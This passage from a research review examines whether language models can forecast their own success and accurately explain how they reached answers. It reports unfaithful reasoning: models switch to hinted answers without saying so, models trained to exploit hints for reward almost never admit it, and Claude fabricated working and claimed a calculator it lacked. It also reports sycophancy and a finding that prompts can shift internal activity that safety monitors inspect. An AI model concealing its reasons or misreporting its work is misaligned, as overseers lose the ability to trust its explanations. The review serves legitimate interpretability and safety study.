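| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Critique and revise the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Prompt the model to reason for longer | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, another model picks the best | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, the model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

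The harness was more accurate than always making four attempts, and cost about half as much. The cost figures are rough, though: on the science questions, critiquing and revising an answer reportedly cost less than a single attempt, even though it includes one. The harness also shows the model its earlier answers and has its own way of choosing between attempts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the scores contributed.

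A smaller test on 100 questions comes closer to answering that. A single attempt got 44.0% right, random retrying with the same average number of attempts as the harness got 45.7%, and the full harness got 47.0%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the gain does not come simply from extra attempts, but the harness beat random retrying by only about one question in 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the harness's score runs from 37% to 57%. Without the initial forecast, the harness scored 45.0%, which is also too close to 47.0% to show whether the forecast helped.

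There is better evidence that the scores identify which answers to keep. When the harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when it stopped at random. Overall accuracy improved little because the model may still be unable to find the right answer after a doubtful one is flagged. Even with four attempts at each of the 100 questions, it got only 53 right at least once.

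The scores were much less useful for choosing between attempts at the same problem. Confidence varied over five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, and picking the attempt with the highest score got 44.0% right, the same as a single attempt. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how hard a problem looks.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong on easy problems. Claude gave itself a 0.30 chance of solving a beginner's programming exercise about which of two hands was raised, apparently because it did not recognise the exercise. After writing a few lines of code, it rated its answer 0.99, and the harness then stopped.

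Cao and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it was the only one of nine models to pass all their checks for discrimination and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash was more like the 95%/85% model. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.82 but missed its actual success rates by 47 points on average. Training a classifier on its results cut the calibration error to 15 points. They did not run the full harness on the other models, and they caution that a classifier trained on 100 problems may not work well on other kinds of task.

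### Why models often don't act on their forecasts

Without a harness, a low forecast often doesn't change how a model works on a problem. Cao and colleagues compared how much reasoning the nine models wrote when their confidence was high and when it was low. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, which seems sensible, but several open-weight models wrote more. No model consistently reasoned more on the problems it was unsure about.

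One reason may be that the prompt doesn't require a decision. In the contract experiment, the prompt gave the stakes and required a yes or no, and the models' decisions followed their forecasts. Servajean and Servajean found a similar effect without asking models for their confidence. When the prompt described one of two answers as high-risk, GPT-5 became less likely to give that answer in all three tasks, and the other models usually did too. An ordinary prompt, by contrast, rarely mentions how long to work on a problem, and the model has no separate step for deciding that. Researchers use the Delegate and Second Chance games, covered in a later section, to study models' choices without relying on stated confidence.

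Training may also contribute. Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to forecast accurately or to save effort on easy problems. Liu and colleagues list possible causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback and on data with few examples of failure or uncertainty. Overconfidence then discourages checking, because another attempt seems to offer little when the predicted chance of success is 90%.

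### Does longer reasoning help?

Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and others, which found that long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones also weakened this ability. The first result may seem surprising, because long reasoning gives models more chances to notice mistakes. Sha and colleagues suggest that many intermediate steps make an answer harder to evaluate. They tested only digit-manipulation tasks, so the effect may not apply to other tasks.

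In the SWE-bench experiment, the reasoning models were no better than the others at forecasting, and some were worse. This may be because a model's own account of its progress stays in its context and makes a high forecast more likely, whether or not the work is going well. That would fit with how the Sonnet models grew more confident on tasks they failed, but nobody in these studies tested it directly.

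Results were more mixed across the nine models that Cao and colleagues examined. In at least six, confidence stated after an attempt discriminated better than the forecast made before it, but in five of the nine, calibration was worse after the attempt. Many of these differences are small, and each model attempted only 100 problems. Still, they suggest that attempting a problem can help a model tell its successes from its failures while making its stated percentages less accurate.

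## Does a model's account of how it solved a problem match what it did?

A model's forecast of whether it will succeed can be checked against the result, but to check its explanation, someone first has to find out how it got its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for a simple sum in March 2025.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers broke Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features affected one another as the model completed "36+59=", and found that it used two routes at the same time.

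One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into another for sums near 92.

The other route found the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number that ends in 9. Together with the 6 in 36, this activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, for the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

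When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features. The account is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but it leaves out the rough estimate and adds a carrying step.

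The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. A model learns to explain sums like this from text written by people, who usually describe carrying. It learns to produce the answer as training adjusts its parameters until they give the right digits, by whatever internal method works. The training text doesn't describe that method, so when someone asks the model how it did the sum, it will most likely describe carrying.

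The addition-table feature also works where no sum is written. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a year that depends on when the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the answer, although the researchers warn that their method captures only part of what happens inside the model.

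Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a comparable mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models represent a number partly as a position on a line, which gives its size, and partly as positions on circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* has the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). The models add two numbers by combining their angles.

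For example, each step on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees. The number 36 sits at 216 degrees because it ends in 6, and 59 sits at 324 degrees because it ends in 9. The angles add up to 540 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180 degrees, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. When the researchers removed the line and circles from GPT-J's internal state for a number, the model got worse at addition by about as much as when they removed the whole state.

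Researchers still disagree about the details of how models do arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Nikankin and colleagues, who concluded that models use a collection of rules of thumb rather than one algorithm. But neither adding angles nor Claude's two routes involves carrying.

### Why an explanation can miss the cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the computation that produces an explanation need not use the information that led to the answer. The model could make up a plausible story from the question and answer alone, as could anyone else who had read both.

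To test this, an experimenter needs to know at least one cause of the answer. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was the answer. On 2,116 questions, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B chose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

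Either the run that produces the explanation makes no use of the expert's opinion, or the opinion affects the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internal activity to find out which was true. In one model, a direction in that activity closely tracked which option the expert had named, and changing the activity along that direction changed the next-word probabilities in the explanation. This seems to show that the expert's opinion affects the explanation.

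A control experiment cast doubt on that. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named and fitted a new direction to them in the same way. Changing the activity along this meaningless direction produced 61 to 76% of the original effect, so most of that effect had nothing to do with the expert's opinion. One test on the fourth model did pass its control, but the edits it compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a causal link between the expert's opinion and the explanation is "not established", but does not rule one out.

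### Hints and chains of thought

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the written steps can be part of how it solves the problem. Anthropic researchers found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features showed it taking the square root of 64, which matched its written working.

The researchers found that the model's account didn't match what it did when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match it. Without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

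Researchers can look for this kind of influence without tracing features. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the fraction of these switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggested answers, for instance from a supposed expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned in training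 to exploit hints for reward, and these models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5, which were flagship models in early 2026. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects, and text hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint.

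| What the hint says about the wrong answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models thus acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or to their own consistency. Young cites a more extreme case from a study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

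We can't conclude from these figures that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' experiment but 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have received updates in between. It is better to compare models from one developer in the same test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than the older QwQ-32B.

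Even within one experiment, the rates depend on the method used to judge the chains of thought. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A chain of thought can mention a hint without admitting to relying on it, and the two methods may distinguish these cases differently.

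Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the working.

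### What silence about a hint means

Some switches in these experiments may be accidental. A model that is uncertain between four options may switch to the hinted one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and by counting only questions that the model got right without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a chain of thought can leave out an influence such as the hint and still describe the reasoning accurately. Suppose a model finds two options almost equally good, and a professor's opinion leads it to choose one. The arguments it writes down may well have contributed to the answer, but the standard test would label the whole chain unfaithful for omitting the opinion.

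A hint might make a model accept an obviously bad argument, or it might slightly bias many sentences in a row without any one of them looking wrong. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes investigating this by restarting the model from different points in its chain of thought and generating many continuations, which shows where the hinted answer becomes more likely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) objects that researchers must design new hint tests for each task. It suggests measuring how much the answer depends on the chain of thought compared with the prompt. When the chain is faithful, the prompt affects the answer through it, whereas an unmentioned hint affects the answer directly.

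Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that most tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. Many of these tests delete the words that an explanation identifies as important and check whether the answer changes. But a model may give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also keep its answer after the deletion because it is relying on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that in this last case the explanation may in fact be unfaithful, since the words it cited made no difference.

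These objections make it hard to judge individual cases or trust exact rates, but they matter much less for large effects. Random variation can't plausibly explain a shift of 64 to 68 points over 2,116 questions, or why the explanations almost never mention the cause. However, in the three cases where the model's size is clear, those explanations came from models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger models may do better.

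### Asking models how they weigh their options

In the hint experiments, a model can give any reasons for its answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead asked for specific numbers whose correct values they already knew.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A flat's score is the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over the five attributes, where *w*ᵢ is the weight of attribute *i* and *x*ᵢ is its value on a common scale. Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher score. The models saw his choices during training, but never the weights.

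The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate queries, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, which they couldn't see, or guess them from common sense, because the weights were random. Without the fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini).

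Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their weights accurately. They showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Finally, they tested both models on 100 new characters for whom they had trained no preferences. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

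| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. They leave open whether the models introspect, because the fine-tuning that taught the preferences may also have taught the models to report them. The results for the models' own preferences are easier to explain without self-knowledge, because an outsider could guess many of those preferences from common sense.

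In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had models and 436 people choose between homes that differed in six attributes, then report how much weight they had given to each. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's reports matched theirs. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people, which looks like a jump between model generations. The models in this experiment had no special training in reporting.

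Freedman and Toni (2026) asked a different question in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* and reached a less favourable result. They had models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

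The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on new problems. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, so the choices followed a fairly consistent pattern. But the attribute a model named had the highest estimated weight only 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

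The 61.0% probably understates how accurate the models were. The researchers identified the most important attribute as the one that most favoured the option they predicted the model would choose. When that prediction was wrong, a model that named an attribute favouring its actual choice was always marked wrong. If models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, the highest possible score would be about 80%, and 61.0% would be roughly three quarters of that. The test also counts only one attribute as correct, even if two mattered almost equally.

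### Where accounts tend to be accurate

In the decision-weight studies, models had to report something unusually easy to describe. The prompt listed a few attributes, the model's choice depended on them in a stable way, and the question used the same terms. It is harder for a model to explain accurately how it adds 36 and 59, because it would have to describe overlapping internal routes that have no everyday names, and a familiar but wrong explanation is easy to give.

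The form of the question probably matters too. Plunkett and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought studies test whether models mention an influence unprompted, whereas they tested whether models could report one when asked. A model that never mentions the professor might still answer accurately if asked "How much did the professor's opinion affect your choice?", but the hint experiments described here didn't ask that.

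Accounts are also more likely to be accurate when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer. In a long calculation, a model may need to write down intermediate results, so the text can't stray far from the computation without spoiling the answer. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks, so in some tasks the answer depended little on the chain.

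Reasoning before a choice had mixed effects in Freedman and Toni's study. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B more often named the attribute estimated to matter most to their choices, in all three subject areas. GPT-5-nano's rate for policies rose from 55% to 75%. The reasoning version of Ministral-3-14B named that attribute less often than the ordinary version in every area, but the researchers also predicted its choices less accurately, so their estimate of what mattered to it may be less reliable.

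All of this comes from comparing studies that used different models and measures. An experiment that changed only the wording of the question, or only the number of factors, would be better evidence.

### Whether a wrong account hurts performance

An explanation that comes after an answer can't affect that answer. Claude correctly answered 95 to an addition problem, then gave an inaccurate description of how it had done so. Its developers didn't need to make its explanations match its methods to train it to add correctly.

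Asking for an explanation can still affect the answer if the request comes first. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which requesting an explanation lowered accuracy, and note that the request may change how the model decides. In the cosine example, the false working came before the answer and led to it. But the user's suggestion caused the error, and a chain of thought that openly followed the suggestion would have reached the same number.

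More accurate models also seem to acknowledge hints more often. In Young's data, the six models that were most accurate without hints acknowledged them 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. With the second method of judging, the gap was larger (96% against 66%). There are exceptions, such as OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which came eighth in accuracy but third in acknowledging hints. More capable models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that acknowledging a hint helps a model answer correctly. *CRoS* presents a training method meant to improve accuracy and faithfulness together, but even if both improve, one need not cause the other.

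Wrong accounts can do more harm to the people who rely on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong, which makes errors harder to catch. Misleading accounts can also lead engineers to work on the wrong fault. Suppose a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 85 instead of 95 because its rough estimate came out at 88, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 85. The mistake would look like a failure to carry the 1, and the model might well explain it that way. Engineers who then gave the model more practice at carrying would be training a step that it never takes.

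## When a self-description is accurate, does it come from inside knowledge?

Suppose a model working on Countdown puzzles correctly predicts that it will leave out one of the four numbers. It may have used information about itself that an outside observer lacks. It may have relied on general knowledge that most models leave numbers out, and expected to do the same. Or it may have inferred the error from its context, for instance from two earlier attempts in the prompt that were each missing a number.

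To separate these explanations, researchers give the same information to another predictor and see whether it does as well. If a second model reads the two failed attempts and makes the same prediction, the attempts were enough. If asking what mistakes AI models make on such puzzles produces an equally good prediction, general knowledge was enough. Only an advantage that remains after these comparisons is evidence of privileged access. The second predictor must also be capable enough for a fair comparison, because a weak model might do worse for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

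### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with several GPT models and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave a model a prompt, such as a list of countries to continue, and asked it to predict a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character, without writing any reasoning first. After "Laos, Peru, Fiji", one model's actual answer was Togo, so the correct prediction was "o".

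Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

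A second experiment trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, but included no questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answer matched the new one 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had only been repeating what it learned about itself in the first round of training, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often.

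Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the letter. They didn't examine the models' internal activity to confirm this, but self-simulation would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For example, the models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. A solution to a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, so a model probably can't simulate that either.

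The ability also depended on training. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Training did not consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

### How similar does an observer have to be?

If a model predicts itself by simulation, it has an advantage because it contains the network that produces the answer. An exact copy would have the same advantage, and a similar network might have much of it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they trained several models to describe what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B.

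In one task, the researchers inserted one of Llama's internal features into another model's input, and that model had to generate a description of the kind of text that activates the feature. If Tokyo, NYC and Paris activate a feature, a good description is "city names". The training descriptions came from standard interpretability methods, and a separate language model scored each new description against a reference.

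| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B's features | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with its internal activity aligned first | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without this alignment | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with no training in explanation | 40.1 |

The close relative did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, but improved by 10 points after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' internal activity. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that one model explains another well when their internal activity is similar. The unrelated models also had a harder task because they received the features in an unfamiliar format. More than one model can therefore have this kind of inside knowledge, although most outside observers still lack it.

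Another task avoided the problem of format because the question was ordinary text. It used hints like those that models often failed to mention in their chains of thought. Qwen3-8B had to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint, and if so, what it would change to. Before training on this task, Qwen rarely predicted any change and was completely right 8.9% of the time. After training, it was completely right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to predict the same things about Qwen, was right 58.1% of the time.

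Training can therefore teach a model to recognise an influence it would otherwise leave out. But the evidence covers only single-letter answers, not worked solutions. The explanations also describe the model as it was before the training, which may have changed how the model answers.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

Animals can't say how confident they are, so psychologists let them skip a test and observe when they choose to. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, turned this idea into two games for language models. The games test whether a model has information about itself that a description could use, but they don't require the model to describe itself.

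In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared each model's choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

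Many models were slightly more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong. After these adjustments, the correlation was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 for the best model when Ackerman used a finer measure of uncertainty, based on how the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. Some models also used misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass on questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on those.

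Models also benefited little from this information in the games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. This is partly because some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. They may have had useful information about their chances but been too reluctant to act on it. Ackerman's adjustments also did not include how other models did on each question, so some of the correlation may reflect some questions being hard for many models.

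In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question again with a message that its earlier answer was wrong, but it isn't shown that answer. To succeed, it has to choose a different answer, which requires some information about what it would have said. Models often change their answers even when they aren't told they were wrong, so Ackerman ran a second version in which the message said only that the response had been lost. A model that changed 20% of its answers after this neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong would score (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.375. Even the best models changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

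A model could raise this score without knowing its earlier answer, for example by guessing at random or picking an option it considers implausible. Ackerman tested for these strategies in three ways:

- On questions the model had originally got wrong, its new answers should be right more often than chance.
- When it changed its answer, it should choose its original second choice more often than chance.
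- Its probabilities should not be more spread out than in the original test, which would suggest that it was answering more randomly.

Ackerman could run all three checks on 12 model set-ups. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored above the neutral version and passed every check on both sets of questions. They all come from OpenAI, so he suspects that something in the company's training contributes to the ability.

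In every case, models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure about. This is odd, because a model that could foresee its answers should find the ones it was sure of easiest to avoid. Ackerman takes this as a sign that models do something different from what people do. The result would also fit a simple mechanism in which the message lowers the probability of whichever answer the model is leaning towards, which changes the outcome only if another option is close behind. That mechanism would still use inside information, but in a very limited way.

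### Reporting and controlling internal activity

Ackerman had to infer an internal signal from models' choices. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, chose the signal themselves. They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. Their version had four steps:

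1. Choose a direction in the model's internal activity, and measure how strongly a sentence moves the activity along it.
2. Turn each measurement into a label, 0 or 1.
3. Put sentences and their labels in the prompt, without explaining what the labels mean.
4. Give the model a new sentence to label, or a label and an instruction to imitate the sentences that have it.

The sentences described moral or immoral behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B labelled new sentences more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best when the chosen direction separated moral sentences from immoral ones. Among the other directions, most of which had no obvious meaning, it did better on the ones along which its activity varied most. Its labels were still much less accurate than its activity would have allowed. Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of what happens inside them. This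 might help explain why Claude didn't mention its rough estimate of 92 when describing how it had added 36 and 59.

However, the label depends on the sentence, which is in the prompt, so another model or a person could work out from the examples that 1 seems to mean "moral". Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. To establish privileged access, they would need to show that an outside model does worse with the same sentences and labels.

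Instructing a model to imitate a label tests whether it can control its internal activity. When a model wrote its own sentence, it could shift its activity simply by writing about something moral. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the instruction still shifted the activity in the right direction, though much less. The effect was generally stronger in larger models. A prompt can therefore change how a model processes a fixed piece of text, even if the model doesn't know what its activity is. This matters for safety because some monitoring systems look for signs of harmful behaviour in internal activity.

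A more direct test is to inject a concept into a model's activity and see whether the model can report it. An observer who sees only the prompt could not identify the concept. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran this test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, describe the result as some functional awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context. Lindsey suggests that models may have a mechanism that detects when their activity is unusual for the context. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, replies that detecting something unusual is several steps short of representing it as a state of one's own that one can reason about.

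### Asking models about their habits

Users often want to know how a model tends to behave rather than what it is about to say. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to test models' knowledge of their own habits, on topics such as cheating on tests and lying under pressure. They tested nine models from six labs, three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without extended reasoning, for 12 entries in all.

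In the sycophancy evaluation, a user disputes a correct answer. The researchers measured how often a model gave in on each academic subject, separately had it predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. The table gives averages over all evaluations with results.

| What the prompt contains | Model asked about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Another source |
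|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' self-reports) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | Not reported | 0.28 (a different model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |

More information helped models predict their own behaviour, but it helped other predictors too. When the prompt included the exact questions, asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. A different model also made better use of a model's record than that model did itself.

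The 0.35 exaggerates how well other models do, because averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors. A fairer test compares a model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the others, a difference of only 0.02.

A model can't show self-knowledge if it behaves just like every other model, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model. The model-specific share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that random measurement error would allow. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, for example, the share would be about 0.56. The estimated shares ranged from about 0.04, for success in different academic subjects, to about 0.97, for following company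 policies in long tasks with tools. Models therefore often had something distinctive to report. In the long tasks, though, they saw only the opening situation, so their predictions may have been poor partly because a long interaction is hard to foresee.

After allowing for other models' behaviour, predictions made with the exact questions still had a small correlation (0.12) with the model's own behaviour. This might be a trace of self-knowledge, but the predictions could also reflect something in the questions that the other models' average missed.

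Models predicted clearly less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was about 15 percentage points when the prompt only described the situation and 9 points when it contained the questions. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small one.

Binder and colleagues tested something different, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answer to a single prompt is present in the activity that produces it, so training can teach a model to report it. A habit is a pattern over hundreds of prompts that isn't present in any single computation, so a model would have to learn about it as a fact. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that this helped the models describe the behaviour in the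 records, but not much beyond it. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to act. If this explanation is right, a model can have some access to the answer it is about to give and still know very little about its habits.

### How much of this applies to solving problems?

Most of the nine evaluations are about conduct, and none covers which method a model used. The closest to problem-solving is the one on success in academic subjects. When the prompt included the exact questions, a model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.43 with its results, compared with 0.40 when it was asked about AI agents in general. Other models' results were a much better guide to which subjects a model would do poorly in, with a correlation of 0.83.

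This is weak evidence against self-knowledge, however, because only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would have had little opportunity to show it. Also, the evaluation tested average success in a subject, whereas a user may want to know whether the model will solve a particular problem.

Binder and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' work on trained predictors, which gave some evidence that a model is better calibrated about what it knows than a second model trained on the same data. This fits the results of the Delegate Game and suggests that a model's forecasts on single questions may draw on some inside knowledge. Descriptions of methods are harder to test this way, because experimenters seldom know what produced an answer as exactly as Plunkett and colleagues knew their models' decision weights.

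### Descriptions that change the behaviour

A self-description can also be accurate because it influenced what the model did next. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then tasks that measured those behaviours. The task came either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a new one, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

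| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

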